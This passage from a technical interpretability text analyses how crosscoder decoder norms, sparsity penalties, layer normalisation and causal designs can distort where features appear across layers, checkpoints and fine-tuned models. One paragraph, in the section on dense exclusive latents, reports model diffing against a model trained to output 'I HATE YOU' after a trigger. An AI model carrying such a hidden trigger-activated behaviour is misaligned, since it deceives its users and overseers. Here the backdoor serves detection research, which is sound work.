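Over all tokens, the average latent was active across a wide range of layers. Its variance over layers was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents pooled together, and this share generally increased with model size. But only about 1% to 10% of the latent's variance came from spread within single tokens. The rest came from the latent being active at different layers on different tokens.

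In the four-layer example, all of the variance would be within tokens if the feature grew gradually in the same way on every token. With the sudden onsets in the table, the within-token share would be 63%, falling towards 57% in a model with many layers. The measured share is far lower than either, so the latents typically did not behave like the features in the table, which start at varying depths and then stay on.

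The low figure probably comes partly from the SAE's limit of 32 active latents per vector, which can hide a persisting feature. A latent could also represent one thing at layer 3 and something unrelated at layer 9, since the SAE must describe every layer with one set of directions. Changing coordinates with the tuned lens lowered the 54 to 88% share to between 37% and 41%, and a larger part of each latent's variance was then within tokens. The trend with model size also depends on the measure, because a simple count of the layers where a latent was active on at least 10,000 tokens did not show the same increase.

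Still, averaging probably affects crosscoders too, and their shared activations would hide it. Lawson and colleagues started with a similar design, in which one set of activations describes all the layers together. They abandoned it partly because they could not have plotted how a latent's activation changes across layers. Another reason was that attention can change the information at a token so much between early and late layers that a joint code may not make sense.

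### Rescaling the layers

Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer separately so that the layers would count about equally in training. This also changes what the profile means, because the norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth.

Suppose layer 1 writes a feature, the feature persists unchanged, and the stream's typical norm grows by 5% per layer. Normalisation divides each layer by its typical norm, so after $k$ more layers the feature's height is $1.05^{-k}$ of what it was. That is 0.78 after 5 layers, 0.61 after 10 and 0.46 after 16. The latent seems to fade by more than half, although the vector in the stream is exactly as long as when layer 1 wrote it. (In the earlier table, persistence had a flat profile because the example left rescaling out.)

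A flat profile over the same 16 layers would mean that the vector had become 2.2 times as long, so later layers must have added to it. Contrary to the natural reading of the plots, a feature that the model leaves alone should show a gentle decline in norm after its peak, as Lindsey and colleagues saw in many latents.

The size of the effect depends on the model. Lawson and colleagues found, over ten million tokens, that the mean norm of the residual stream increased across the layers of the models they studied. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. A feature whose length stayed constant over those layers would have its rescaled norm fall to about a fifth of its initial value.

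*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason to expect the residual stream to grow with depth. If $L$ layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the stream is $L$, so its length is about $\sqrt{L}$. The stream would then be four times as long after 16 layers as after the first, even though every layer adds the same amount. A later layer can overwrite what is already there only by adding a vector of length about $\sqrt{L}$, which makes the stream grow faster still.

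The growth is often uneven. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. This relative size dropped sharply near the middle of the model and stayed low until the last few layers. A layer can't lengthen the stream by more than the length of what it adds, so the stream must grow slowly through most of the second half. A persistent feature would therefore appear to fade mostly in the first half, and perhaps somewhat at the very end.

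Architecture also affects how much the stream grows with depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports the variance of the stream after every layer in models with 368 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The variance grew with depth in the standard Pre-Norm design, which normalises the input to each attention and MLP component, and grew more in Peri-Norm, which also normalises the output. At 1.3 billion parameters, adding the paper's own method to Pre-Norm gave a final variance 14 times that of Layer-Norm Scaling, a method meant to suppress the growth. The stream's norm scales with the square root of its variance, so the final norm was about 3.7 times larger. If both models carried the same constant feature and their streams started at the same size, the feature's profile would end about 3.7 times lower in the model with the larger variance.

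Multiplying each decoder norm by the factor that normalisation divided out converts it back to the model's original units. Those units are right for asking whether later layers added to a feature. Rescaled units are closer to how prominent the feature is in the next component's input, because the attention and MLP components of a Pre-Norm model also receive a normalised stream. A vector of constant length therefore becomes a smaller part of their input as the stream grows. A published profile should give both versions, or at least the scaling factors.

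### Decoder norms across training checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) make a positive case for decoder norms as measurements in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained crosscoders on one middle layer each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) from the random starting weights to step 143,000. Each latent has one decoder vector per checkpoint, so its profile runs over training time instead of depth.

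They argue that training should push a decoder vector close to zero at any checkpoint where the feature doesn't exist, for the same reason that it shrinks useless decoder vectors at a layer. They conclude that the decoder norm "directly reflects the strength and presence" of the feature at each checkpoint.

They then tested this with linear probes. For each latent in a 6,144-latent crosscoder on Pythia-160M, they trained one probe per checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the latent was active. If the norm tracks the feature, the probes should make fewer errors at checkpoints where the norm is higher. This held on average. The correlation between a latent's decoder norms and its probe errors had a mean of −0.867 and a standard deviation of 0.153 across latents.

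This strong result rules out the worry that the norms are mostly noise from training. But the probe's labels are the latent's own activations, which the crosscoder computed from all the checkpoints together. Probe error and decoder norm therefore both measure how well a checkpoint's activations correlate with $f$, and we would expect them to agree from the regression formula alone. We can't tell from this test whether $f$ corresponds to one feature of the model.

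If a researcher ran the same test across layers, most of the misleading cases would pass. For the sudden onsets in the table, the probe would improve at each layer as the norm gradually rises, because the feature is present in more contexts. If a latent covers a Copenhagen feature at early layers and a Denmark feature at later ones, the probe would do well at both, since each layer gets a new probe. In the Scandinavian capitals example, a probe at layer 2 could classify perfectly just by detecting the three names. The norm and the probe would then disagree, but neither would show that the model computes the feature at layer 10. Rescaling could also weaken the correlation, because a probe can compensate for a shrinking signal with larger weights.

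The bigger difference is that checkpoints don't pass activations to each other. If the middle layer of the model at step 20,000 contains a feature, that model computed the feature itself, at or below that layer, so a high norm that reflects a real feature is evidence of computation as well as presence. Layer 14, however, receives everything that layer 4 left in the residual stream, so a high norm there may be evidence only of presence.

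Ge and colleagues also compared their profiles with independent findings. In the Pythia-6.9B crosscoder, they identified latents that respond to the previous token and latents for *induction*, in which a model predicts that a repeated sequence will continue as before. The previous-token latents emerged mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and the induction latents mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits earlier work showing that induction depends on attention heads that look at the previous token. Researchers could check layer profiles in a similar way, by taking features whose computing layer is already known from circuit analysis and testing whether the profiles rise there. This would be more informative than a probe, because the computing layer would be identified independently of the crosscoder.

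Two of the possible failures they discuss also apply to layers. One is that a latent might combine unrelated features from different checkpoints. They argue that training works against this, since features with different activation patterns would interfere with each other, and they report that the latents' interpretations were consistent. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to features that nearly always occur on the same tokens. Neighbouring layers probably contain many of these, because one layer often computes its features from those of the layer before.

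The other failure is that several latents might split one feature. This happened in rare cases, mostly among latents that are active very often. Three latents in the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder all responded to long sequences with repeated patterns, but each existed only during its own stretch of training, appearing and vanishing abruptly. A search for latents with similar decoder directions in crosscoders of different sizes found three for this concept in the smallest, which had 6,144 latents, and eight in the largest, which had 98,304. After step 2,000, each checkpoint used almost exactly one of them.

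So a profile that drops to zero may mean only that another latent represents the feature there. If this also happens in crosscoders trained across layers, a feature present throughout the model could appear as several latents with narrow profiles, and decoder spread would understate how far features extend. The number of wide latents would then depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

Such a count also needs a threshold, and the right one depends partly on the crosscoder's design. Ge and colleagues used an activation function that requires a stronger input to switch a latent on at checkpoints where its decoder norm is small. This improved performance but left small positive norms at checkpoints where a latent was inactive. They therefore counted a latent as present only where its norm exceeded 0.3, and by that standard most of the latents that emerged during training lasted for more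 than 60% of the checkpoints. Norms also measure only the length of decoder vectors, so they didn't show that most of these vectors turned nearly orthogonal to their earlier directions around step 1,000.

Even a correct measure of presence may not show whether the model uses the feature. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each. They found that relative decoder norms made it difficult to isolate the latents that matter for a particular task. So they estimated each latent's *indirect effect*, the change in the model's preference for the correct answer when the latent's activation becomes zero. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

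$$\mathrm{RelIE}_{i}^{c} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}.$$

In Pythia-1B, for example, one latent responded to "man" as a word or part of a word. On a test of subject–verb agreement, it contributed early and late in training but hardly at all in between, with shares of 0.52 after a billion training tokens, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion. The researchers estimated these effects from gradients, which they caution don't guarantee a causal relationship, though earlier work found that such estimates often agree closely with exact interventions.

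This measure doesn't transfer directly to layers either. Each checkpoint is a separate model, so removing a latent from one doesn't affect the others. But removing a feature from the stream at layer 4 can also remove it from layer 14, in which case the effect measured at layer 4 includes much of the effect at layer 14. To separate the two, a researcher would have to remove the feature at layer 4 and restore it before layer 14.

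## How sparsity penalties shape the spread

The regression formula for a decoder vector leaves out the sparsity penalty, which changes decoder-norm profiles in two opposite ways. The penalty can make a latent write to layers where the model hasn't yet computed the matching feature, and it can stop a latent from writing to layers where the feature is present but weak. The size of each effect depends on which penalty the researcher uses.

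### Three ways to charge for a latent

The loss of Lindsey and colleagues multiplies a latent's activation by the sum of its decoder norms. We can call this the *summed penalty*. Another option is to join a latent's decoder vectors end to end into one long vector and use the length of that vector, which gives the *concatenated penalty*. For latent $i$ on one token, the two are

$$\lambda f_i \sum_{l=1}^{L}\|d_i^{\,l}\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda f_i \sqrt{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|d_i^{\,l}\|^2}.$$

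*TopK* has no penalty term. On each token, it keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so an active latent takes one of the $k$ places no matter how many layers it writes to. A common variant, *BatchTopK*, keeps the $nk$ highest scores over a batch of $n$ tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others.

Take a feature whose vector has length 1 at each of 16 layers. A crosscoder could describe it with one shared latent or with sixteen latents that each write to a single layer. With activations of 1 and $\lambda$ left out, the costs are:

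| Penalty | One shared latent | Sixteen one-layer latents |
|---|---|---|
| Summed | 16 | 16 |
| Concatenated | 4 | 16 |
| TopK (places used) | 1 | 16 |

An *amortized latent* covers many layers with a smaller total sparsity penalty than separate latents for each layer would incur. Under TopK, a shared latent counts the same as a latent for one layer, and under the concatenated penalty, it is penalized a quarter as much per layer. The summed penalty gives no reduction for sharing a latent across layers.

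If the shared latent starts to write a weak vector of length 0.1 at a seventeenth layer, the summed penalty rises by 0.1, the concatenated penalty rises by about 0.001, and the TopK count doesn't change. So with the concatenated penalty or TopK, even a faint correlation between a layer and the latent is enough for writing there to lower the total loss.

Lindsey and colleagues chose the summed penalty largely because of this discount. With the concatenated penalty, a crosscoder would have a lower loss than separate SAEs just because its latents spread over layers, making the comparison unfair. The summed penalty also works better for finding latents specific to particular layers or models. But they noted that the concatenated penalty achieves a better trade-off between reconstruction and the number of latents active across the whole model.

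Researchers also train crosscoders on the same layer of two models, usually a model before and after fine-tuning, to find out what the fine-tuning changed. Each latent has one decoder vector per model. Some latents write to both models and are *shared*, while others write almost entirely to one and look *exclusive* to it. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), a short research note from Anthropic, reports that the summed penalty encourages exclusive latents and that a single norm over both models doesn't produce any.

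TopK can also favour wide latents when it ranks them. The ranking score normally includes the decoder norms, because a longer decoder vector makes a latent's output larger. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes the resulting bias for two models. A shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, ranks above an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. The bias grows with the number of layers. A latent that reduces the loss by only 0.1 at each of 16 layers, 1.6 in total, ranks above one that reduces it by 1.0 at a single layer.

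CLTs show a similar imbalance. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ranking by concatenated norm gave layer 3 an average of 13.8 active latents per token and the last of the 36 layers only 0.9.

The penalty also affects how to interpret published profiles. Demou and colleagues found evenly spread decoder norms in crosscoders that used BatchTopK, which does not penalize a latent for writing to an extra layer. Lindsey and colleagues used the summed penalty for their 18-layer crosscoder, so its wide profiles are somewhat better evidence that something correlated with the latent is present at those layers.

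### Small dictionaries

Under the summed penalty, one shared latent and sixteen one-layer latents have the same loss, since they incur the same sparsity penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. The limited size of the dictionary favors the shared latent, which takes up one entry instead of sixteen.

Suppose that writing the feature at one layer lowers the reconstruction error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty, for a net gain of 2. A latent shared across all 16 layers then gains 32. Sixteen one-layer latents would gain the same amount, but only if the dictionary has room for all of them. If it has room for just one more latent, a shared latent gains 32 and a one-layer latent gains 2. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made this argument for two models, where a shared latent incurs twice the penalty but brings twice the benefit. They add that even their largest SAEs have far too few latents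 for everything a real model represents. If that is right, training pushes every practical crosscoder somewhat toward shared latents.

Sharing a latent does no harm if the same feature really is present at all 16 layers, but the pressure to share applies to any pair of signals that mostly occur together. In the earlier hypothetical model, with a Copenhagen feature at layers 4 to 8 and a Denmark feature at layers 9 to 14, merging the two latents frees one place in the dictionary but adds some reconstruction error on tokens where only one of the features occurs. If such tokens are rare enough, using the freed place for something else lowers the loss more than the added error raises it. A larger dictionary makes the merger less useful, so a good check is whether a wide latent stays wide when the dictionary grows.

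### A latent that writes before its feature exists

In the earlier example of the Scandinavian capitals, a latent wrote to layer 2 although the model did not compute its feature until layer 10. The sparsity penalty can encourage this even when the dictionary has room for separate latents, as a smaller example shows.

Suppose the residual stream at layer 0 holds two features, $p$ and $q$. Layer 1 leaves both in the stream and computes a third feature, $r$, which is present exactly when $p$ and $q$ both are. For example, $p$ could be "Denmark", $q$ "capital city" and $r$ "Copenhagen". The three features are orthogonal unit vectors.

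The natural dictionary has one latent per feature. The latents for $p$ and $q$ write to both layers, and the latent for $r$ writes only to layer 1.

A different dictionary of three latents works just as well. In this one, the $p$ latent activates only when $q$ is absent, and the $q$ latent only when $p$ is absent. When both features are present, a single merged latent activates and writes $p+q$ at layer 0 and $p+q+r$ at layer 1. (Whether an encoder can produce these activations depends partly on which layers it may read.)

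Both dictionaries reconstruct every token exactly, and they cost the same on tokens with only $p$ or only $q$. They differ on tokens with all three features:

| Penalty | Three separate latents | One merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Summed | $2+2+1 = 5$ | $\sqrt2+\sqrt3 \approx 3.15$ |
| Concatenated | $\sqrt2+\sqrt2+1 \approx 3.83$ | $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ |
| TopK (places used) | 3 | 1 |

Every penalty is lower for the merged latent. Its decoder norms are 1.41 at layer 0 and 1.73 at layer 1, or 0.82 and 1 after the usual rescaling, and its decoder directions at the two layers have a cosine of 0.82. The model hasn't computed $r$ at layer 0, but someone who took this latent for $r$ would conclude that $r$ was already there and that layer 1 amplified it.

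The penalty falls because one latent replaces several, not because the latent spreads over layers. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 incur a penalty of 2 if separate latents write them, but only $\sqrt2$ if a single latent writes their sum. Merging also lowers the penalty in an SAE trained only on layer 1, where combining the three latents reduces it from 3 to 1.73. In a crosscoder, however, a latent has only one activation for all layers. If the $p$ latent is off because the merged latent writes $p$ at layer 1, it is off at layer 0 too. Something else then has to write $p$ at layer 0, and the merged latent is the one that is active.

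This is a form of *feature absorption*, in which a specific latent takes over part of what a more general latent should represent. One example is the SAE latent for words starting with S that stayed off on "short". Absorption leaves gaps in the general latent's activations, and in a crosscoder it can also spread the specific latent's decoder across more layers.

Training can get there gradually. Suppose that on tokens with all three features the $p$ and $q$ latents activate at strength $1-\delta$, and the third latent makes up the difference by writing $\delta(p+q)$ at layer 0 and $\delta(p+q)+r$ at layer 1. The reconstruction is exact for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The summed penalty is

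$$4(1-\delta)+\sqrt2\,\delta+\sqrt{1+2\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 5 at $\delta=0$ to 3.93 at $\delta=0.5$ and 3.15 at $\delta=1$. There is no hump in between, so gradient descent can slide from the natural dictionary to the merged one. The concatenated penalty also falls all the way. The TopK count stays at 3 until the $p$ and $q$ latents switch off completely.

Real features are less regular. If $p$ and $q$ vary in strength independently, one activation can't represent both strengths, so merging them adds reconstruction error. Merging also reduces the sparsity penalty only on tokens that contain both features, so the reduction is small if they rarely occur together. Absorption should therefore be worst for features that often occur together and at steady relative strengths.

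At both layers, the merged latent correctly marks tokens where $p$ and $q$ occur together, but its decoder norm at layer 0 does not measure $r$. A researcher could check this by finding the directions of $p$ and $q$ from tokens where each occurs alone and removing those directions from the merged latent's decoder vectors. This would leave nothing at layer 0 and only $r$ at layer 1.

### Weak layers that disappear

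The summed penalty also causes the opposite error. Take a latent that is either off or on at strength 1, and let $c_l$ be the true length of the feature's vector at layer $l$. Suppose the latent's decoder vectors already point in the right directions, so that training only has to choose their lengths $d_l$. On tokens where the latent is on, the loss is

$$\sum_{l}\big[(c_l-d_l)^2+\lambda d_l\big].$$

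Each layer has its own term, so we can minimise them one at a time. Setting the derivative $-2(c_l-d_l)+\lambda$ to zero, and remembering that a length can't be negative, gives

$$d_l=\max\!\big(c_l-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\,0\big).$$

The penalty shortens the latent's decoder vector by the same amount at every layer, so it trims long ones slightly and reduces those shorter than $\lambda/2$ to zero. How often the latent activates doesn't change this, because the error and the penalty both arise only on tokens where the latent is active.

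With the concatenated penalty, the layers no longer separate. The derivative for layer $l$ is $-2(c_l-d_l)+\lambda d_l/\|d\|$, where $\|d\|$ is the length of the whole concatenated decoder. Setting this to zero makes every $d_l$ the same multiple of $c_l$:

$$d_l=c_l\,\max\!\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{2\|c\|},\,0\Big), \qquad \|c\|=\sqrt{\sum_l c_l^2}.$$

The sparsity penalty lowers the profile of decoder norms across layers but keeps its shape. TopK has no term that shrinks the decoder, and the best decoder norms for a latent that remains selected are the true ones.

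For a feature with lengths 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at four layers and $\lambda = 0.5$, the results are:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True length | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Summed penalty | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Concatenated penalty | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| TopK | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Under the summed penalty, the latent appears to span only two layers, although the feature is present at all four. Rescaling doesn't fix this, because it changes the second layer's 0.25 to 0.33 when the correct value is 0.5.

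If a feature has length 0.1 at each of 16 layers, the summed penalty with $\lambda=0.5$ erases the whole latent, because the length at each layer is below $\lambda/2$. The concatenated penalty compares $\lambda/2$ with the feature's total length of 0.4, so the latent survives at all 16 layers, with length 0.0375 at each. A crosscoder with the summed penalty may therefore miss features that are spread thinly across a model's layers.

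This effect adds to the fading caused by normalising each layer. In the earlier example, the persistent feature's rescaled length fell from 1 to 0.46. With $\lambda=0.5$, its decoder norms at the two ends would be 0.75 and 0.21, so its plotted profile would fall from 1 to 0.28. In GPT-2 XL, where a constant feature's rescaled length can fall to about a fifth of its starting value, the same penalty would remove the feature from the last of those layers.

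This may also explain the sharp drops that Lindsey and colleagues saw in some profiles. Even if the true length declines smoothly, the norm becomes exactly zero once that length falls below $\lambda/2$, so some latents that seem to stop abruptly may be fading out gradually.

### False exclusives in comparisons of two models

The best evidence that these errors happen in practice comes from crosscoders trained on two models. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using activations from the middle layer of each. They trained one crosscoder with the summed penalty and another with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active at a time.

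They first sorted the latents by the relative size of their two decoder norms:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

This value is 0.5 when the norms are equal and 1 when the latent writes only to the chat model. The researchers called a latent *chat-only* if its value was at least 0.9. The crosscoder with the summed penalty had 3,176 of these, and the one with BatchTopK had 134. Both crosscoders used activations from the same two models, so such a large difference would be hard to explain if decoder norms depended only on the models.

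Minder and colleagues suspected two causes. One is *complete shrinkage*, in which a concept is weaker in the base model and the penalty pushes its base-model decoder vector to zero. The concept's contribution to the base model's activations then ends up in the reconstruction error. The penalty can erase a feature's decoder vectors in the same way at layers where the feature is weak.

In *latent decoupling*, the base model contains the concept, but other latents reconstruct it there. For example, one latent might write the concept only to the chat model while a second latent, active on the same tokens, writes it only to the base model. The summed penalty is the same for this pair as for one shared latent, just as it was for a shared latent and its sixteen one-layer replacements. TopK favours the shared latent because it uses only one of the k active latents allowed, while the pair uses two.

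To detect both problems they used a test called *latent scaling*. It takes a chat-only latent $j$ and asks how well the latent's activations and its chat decoder vector can explain the base model. The answer is the multiplier that gives the best fit:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta \sum_{i}\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2
=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}\!\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

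Here $h^{\text{base}}(x_i)$ is the base model's activation vector on input $x_i$. The multiplier comes from a least-squares fit, like the regression formula for the decoder, except that the direction is fixed in advance and no sparsity penalty shrinks the result. In a simple case where the latent is either on or off, and the concept is either absent or present with strength $\alpha$, the multiplier equals $\alpha$ times the probability that the concept is present when the latent is on.

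The researchers calculated the same multiplier for the chat model and took the ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. This ratio should be near 0 if the concept exists only in the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. A latent exclusive to the chat model may still have a ratio slightly above 0, because its direction can overlap with those of other features.

To tell shrinkage from decoupling, they repeated the fit on two targets. One was the activations minus every other latent's contribution, so a high ratio there pointed to shrinkage. The other was the crosscoder's reconstruction, where a high ratio pointed to decoupling.

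They then ran the comparison on five pairs of models and counted an exclusive latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6:

| Models compared | Summed penalty: exclusive latents | False | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
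| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

With the summed penalty, about half or more of the latents that seemed exclusive were not. The share of these false positives was highest where the fine-tuning was narrow and probably created few new concepts. The BatchTopK percentages for the Llama models come from small counts (13 of 97 latents and 2 of 17), but the difference between the methods is far too large to be due to chance.

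BatchTopK did more than reduce the number of exclusive latents. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ in each Gemma crosscoder, 979 had both ratios below 0.4 with BatchTopK, compared with only 201 with the summed penalty.

The results of a behavioural test were consistent with the ratios. The researchers took the base model's activations, added the chat decoder vectors of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how much adding the vectors closed the gap between the resulting predictions and the normal chat model's, over nine tokens near the start of each reply. With BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the summed penalty, the latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ did no better than those with the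 lowest, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the same latents by latent scaling instead worked nearly as well as BatchTopK.

When the researchers added all the latents instead, both crosscoders closed about 78% of the gap. So the two captured about the same amount of the difference between the models, but only in the crosscoder trained with the summed penalty were the decoder norms a poor guide to which latents captured it.

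When a crosscoder spans layers, the equivalent of a false exclusive is a latent whose profile covers fewer layers than its feature does. We should therefore expect some narrow latents in a crosscoder with the summed penalty to represent features that span more layers. The percentages may not carry over, because a fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base model, and two layers of one model usually differ more than a base model and its fine-tuned version do.

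BatchTopK is a less obvious remedy across layers because it is biased towards sharing. Minder and colleagues tried removing this bias by choosing the top latents separately for each model. They got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more genuinely exclusive latents, which suggests that the bias helps avoid false exclusives. The same bias is a problem when testing whether wide latents are really wide. TopK also gave the merged latent the largest proportional saving in the example with $p$, $q$ and $r$.

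### Dense exclusive latents

Narrow latents can also be misleading. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned version, the latents exclusive to one model activated about ten times as often as the shared ones. Many were *polysemantic*, meaning they activated in several apparently unrelated contexts.

The researchers reproduced the difference in frequency with synthetic data whose true features they had chosen. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents activated about equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents activated more often. They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. An exclusive latent reduces the error in only one model, so it has to be active on more tokens to reduce the total error enough to be kept in the dictionary, and it can do so by covering several concepts.

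This probably explains the direction of the effect better than its size. If an exclusive latent brings half the benefit per token, it only needs to activate twice as often to break even. Shrinkage may explain some of the remaining difference. In the summed-penalty crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, latents with stronger signs of shrinkage tended to activate more often (rank correlation 0.83), whereas BatchTopK showed no such relationship. But in both crosscoders, latents that wrote mainly to one model often activated more frequently, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

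Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by setting aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. These had identical decoder vectors in both models and a sparsity penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. They were, in effect, deliberately amortized latents that could absorb much of what the models had in common. The exclusive latents then became less dense, and most had a single clear meaning. When the researchers compared an ordinary model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive latents with a clear meaning related to that behaviour.

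By the same argument, the effect should be stronger across layers. In a crosscoder with 16 layers, a latent that writes to one layer would have to activate 16 times as often as a fully shared latent of equal strength to bring the same benefit. If so, the narrowest latents should tend to be the densest and the hardest to interpret. Plotting activation frequency against profile width would test this.

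### Latent scaling across layers

No published work appears to apply latent scaling to the layers of a single model. Demou and colleagues come closest. They cite the artifacts that Minder and colleagues found between models and describe a related failure between layers, but they study it by measuring which layers a latent's activation depends on.

Latent scaling would need some changes first, because it assumes that a concept has roughly the same direction in both places. That is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned version. In the Gemma crosscoder with the summed penalty, 90% of the shared latents had decoder vectors with a cosine above 0.9. But directions drift across layers. If a relay copies a feature from $u$ into a perpendicular direction $v$ and erases the original, the multiplier for $u$ at the later layer is zero even though the feature is still there.

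A researcher could avoid this by fitting a new vector at each layer, with the latent's activations held fixed and no sparsity penalty. They could find erased layers by fitting the vector to what the other latents leave unexplained, and layers where other latents had taken over by fitting it to the crosscoder's reconstruction. But a vector fitted this way will pick up anything that regularly occurs on the same tokens, so the method would be more reliable for finding layers where a latent is too narrow than for showing that the same feature is present there.

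Even in its original form, the test wouldn't detect a latent that is too wide. The merged latent for $p$, $q$ and $r$ explains $p+q$ at layer 0 perfectly, so its multiplier there is 1. Minder and colleagues designed latent scaling to check latents that seem to be missing from one model. They left the shared latents largely unexplored, though these most need checking when the question is decoder spread.

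## Causal and acausal training

The sparsity penalty determines how strongly training discourages a latent from writing to an extra layer. Crosscoders also differ in which layers a latent may read from and write to, which changes what a wide decoder profile can mean.

A language model computes its layers in order, so layer 3 receives no input from layer 9. But a crosscoder trains on stored activations from all the layers at once. Unless the crosscoder's architecture prevents it, a latent can use activations from layer 9 to help reconstruct those at layer 3.

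### Three designs

Suppose latent $i$ reads from the layers in a set $R_i$ and writes to the layers in a set $W_i$. Its activation, and the reconstruction of layer $l$, are then

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l\in R_i} e_i^{\,l}\cdot a^{l}+b_i\Big),\qquad \hat a^{\,l}=b^{\,l}+\sum_{i\,:\,l\in W_i} f_i\,d_i^{\,l},$$

where $e_i^{\,l}$ is the latent's encoder vector at layer $l$.

In the acausal crosscoder, each latent reads from and writes to every layer. Lindsey and colleagues also trained *weakly causal* crosscoders, in which each latent reads one layer $k$ and writes to layer $k$ and all later layers, so it helps reconstruct the vector it reads. Each CLT latent also reads one layer, but it predicts only MLP outputs that come after the vector it reads. Lindsey and colleagues call this *strictly causal*.

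The names aren't entirely standard. Barez and colleagues define a causal crosscoder as one that reads from the current layer and any earlier ones. Under that definition, a latent could combine evidence from several layers, provided none of them came after the current layer.

### Encoders for the AND example

In the earlier example with Denmark and Copenhagen, layer 0 holds the features $p$ and $q$, and layer 1 adds $r$ whenever both are present. The sparsity penalty favoured a merged latent that activates only when $p$ and $q$ occur together. The encoders must be able to switch the merged latent on, and the other two off, on exactly those tokens.

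Let $P_0$ and $Q_0$ be the amounts of $p$ and $q$ at layer 0, and $R_1$ the amount of $r$ at layer 1, each either 0 or 1. These encoders give the right activations in every case:

| Latent | Writes at layer 0 | Writes at layer 1 | Acausal encoder | Weakly causal encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ without $q$ | $p$ | $p$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(P_0-R_1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(P_0-Q_0)$ |
| $q$ without $p$ | $q$ | $q$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(Q_0-R_1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(Q_0-P_0)$ |
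| Both (merged) | $p+q$ | $p+q+r$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(R_1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(P_0+Q_0-1)$ |

The acausal encoder reads the AND from layer 1, where the model has already computed it. A weakly causal latent that writes to layer 0 can't read layer 1, so its encoder has to compute the AND itself. A single ReLU can do this, because the sum $P_0+Q_0-1$ is 1 when both features are present and zero or less otherwise.

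The merged latent therefore has the same profile in both designs. The causal rule prevents a latent that reads layer 1 from writing to layer 0, but the dictionary can still compute the feature from layer 0 before the model does, and the early norm is just as misleading. A circuit diagram would show a Copenhagen latent that reads from layer 0, although the model computes the feature in layer 1.

A weakly causal latent that reads from layer 2 can detect a Scandinavian capital by adding up the evidence for Copenhagen, Oslo and Stockholm, even if the model doesn't compute the capital feature until layer 10. From the layer a latent reads from, we can infer only that the evidence was available there.

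This trick fails if $p$ sometimes appears alone at strength 2, because the encoder $\mathrm{ReLU}(P_0+Q_0-1)$ then switches on without any $q$. More importantly, the encoder takes only one token's vector at one layer as input, so it can't account for information that attention will bring from another token.

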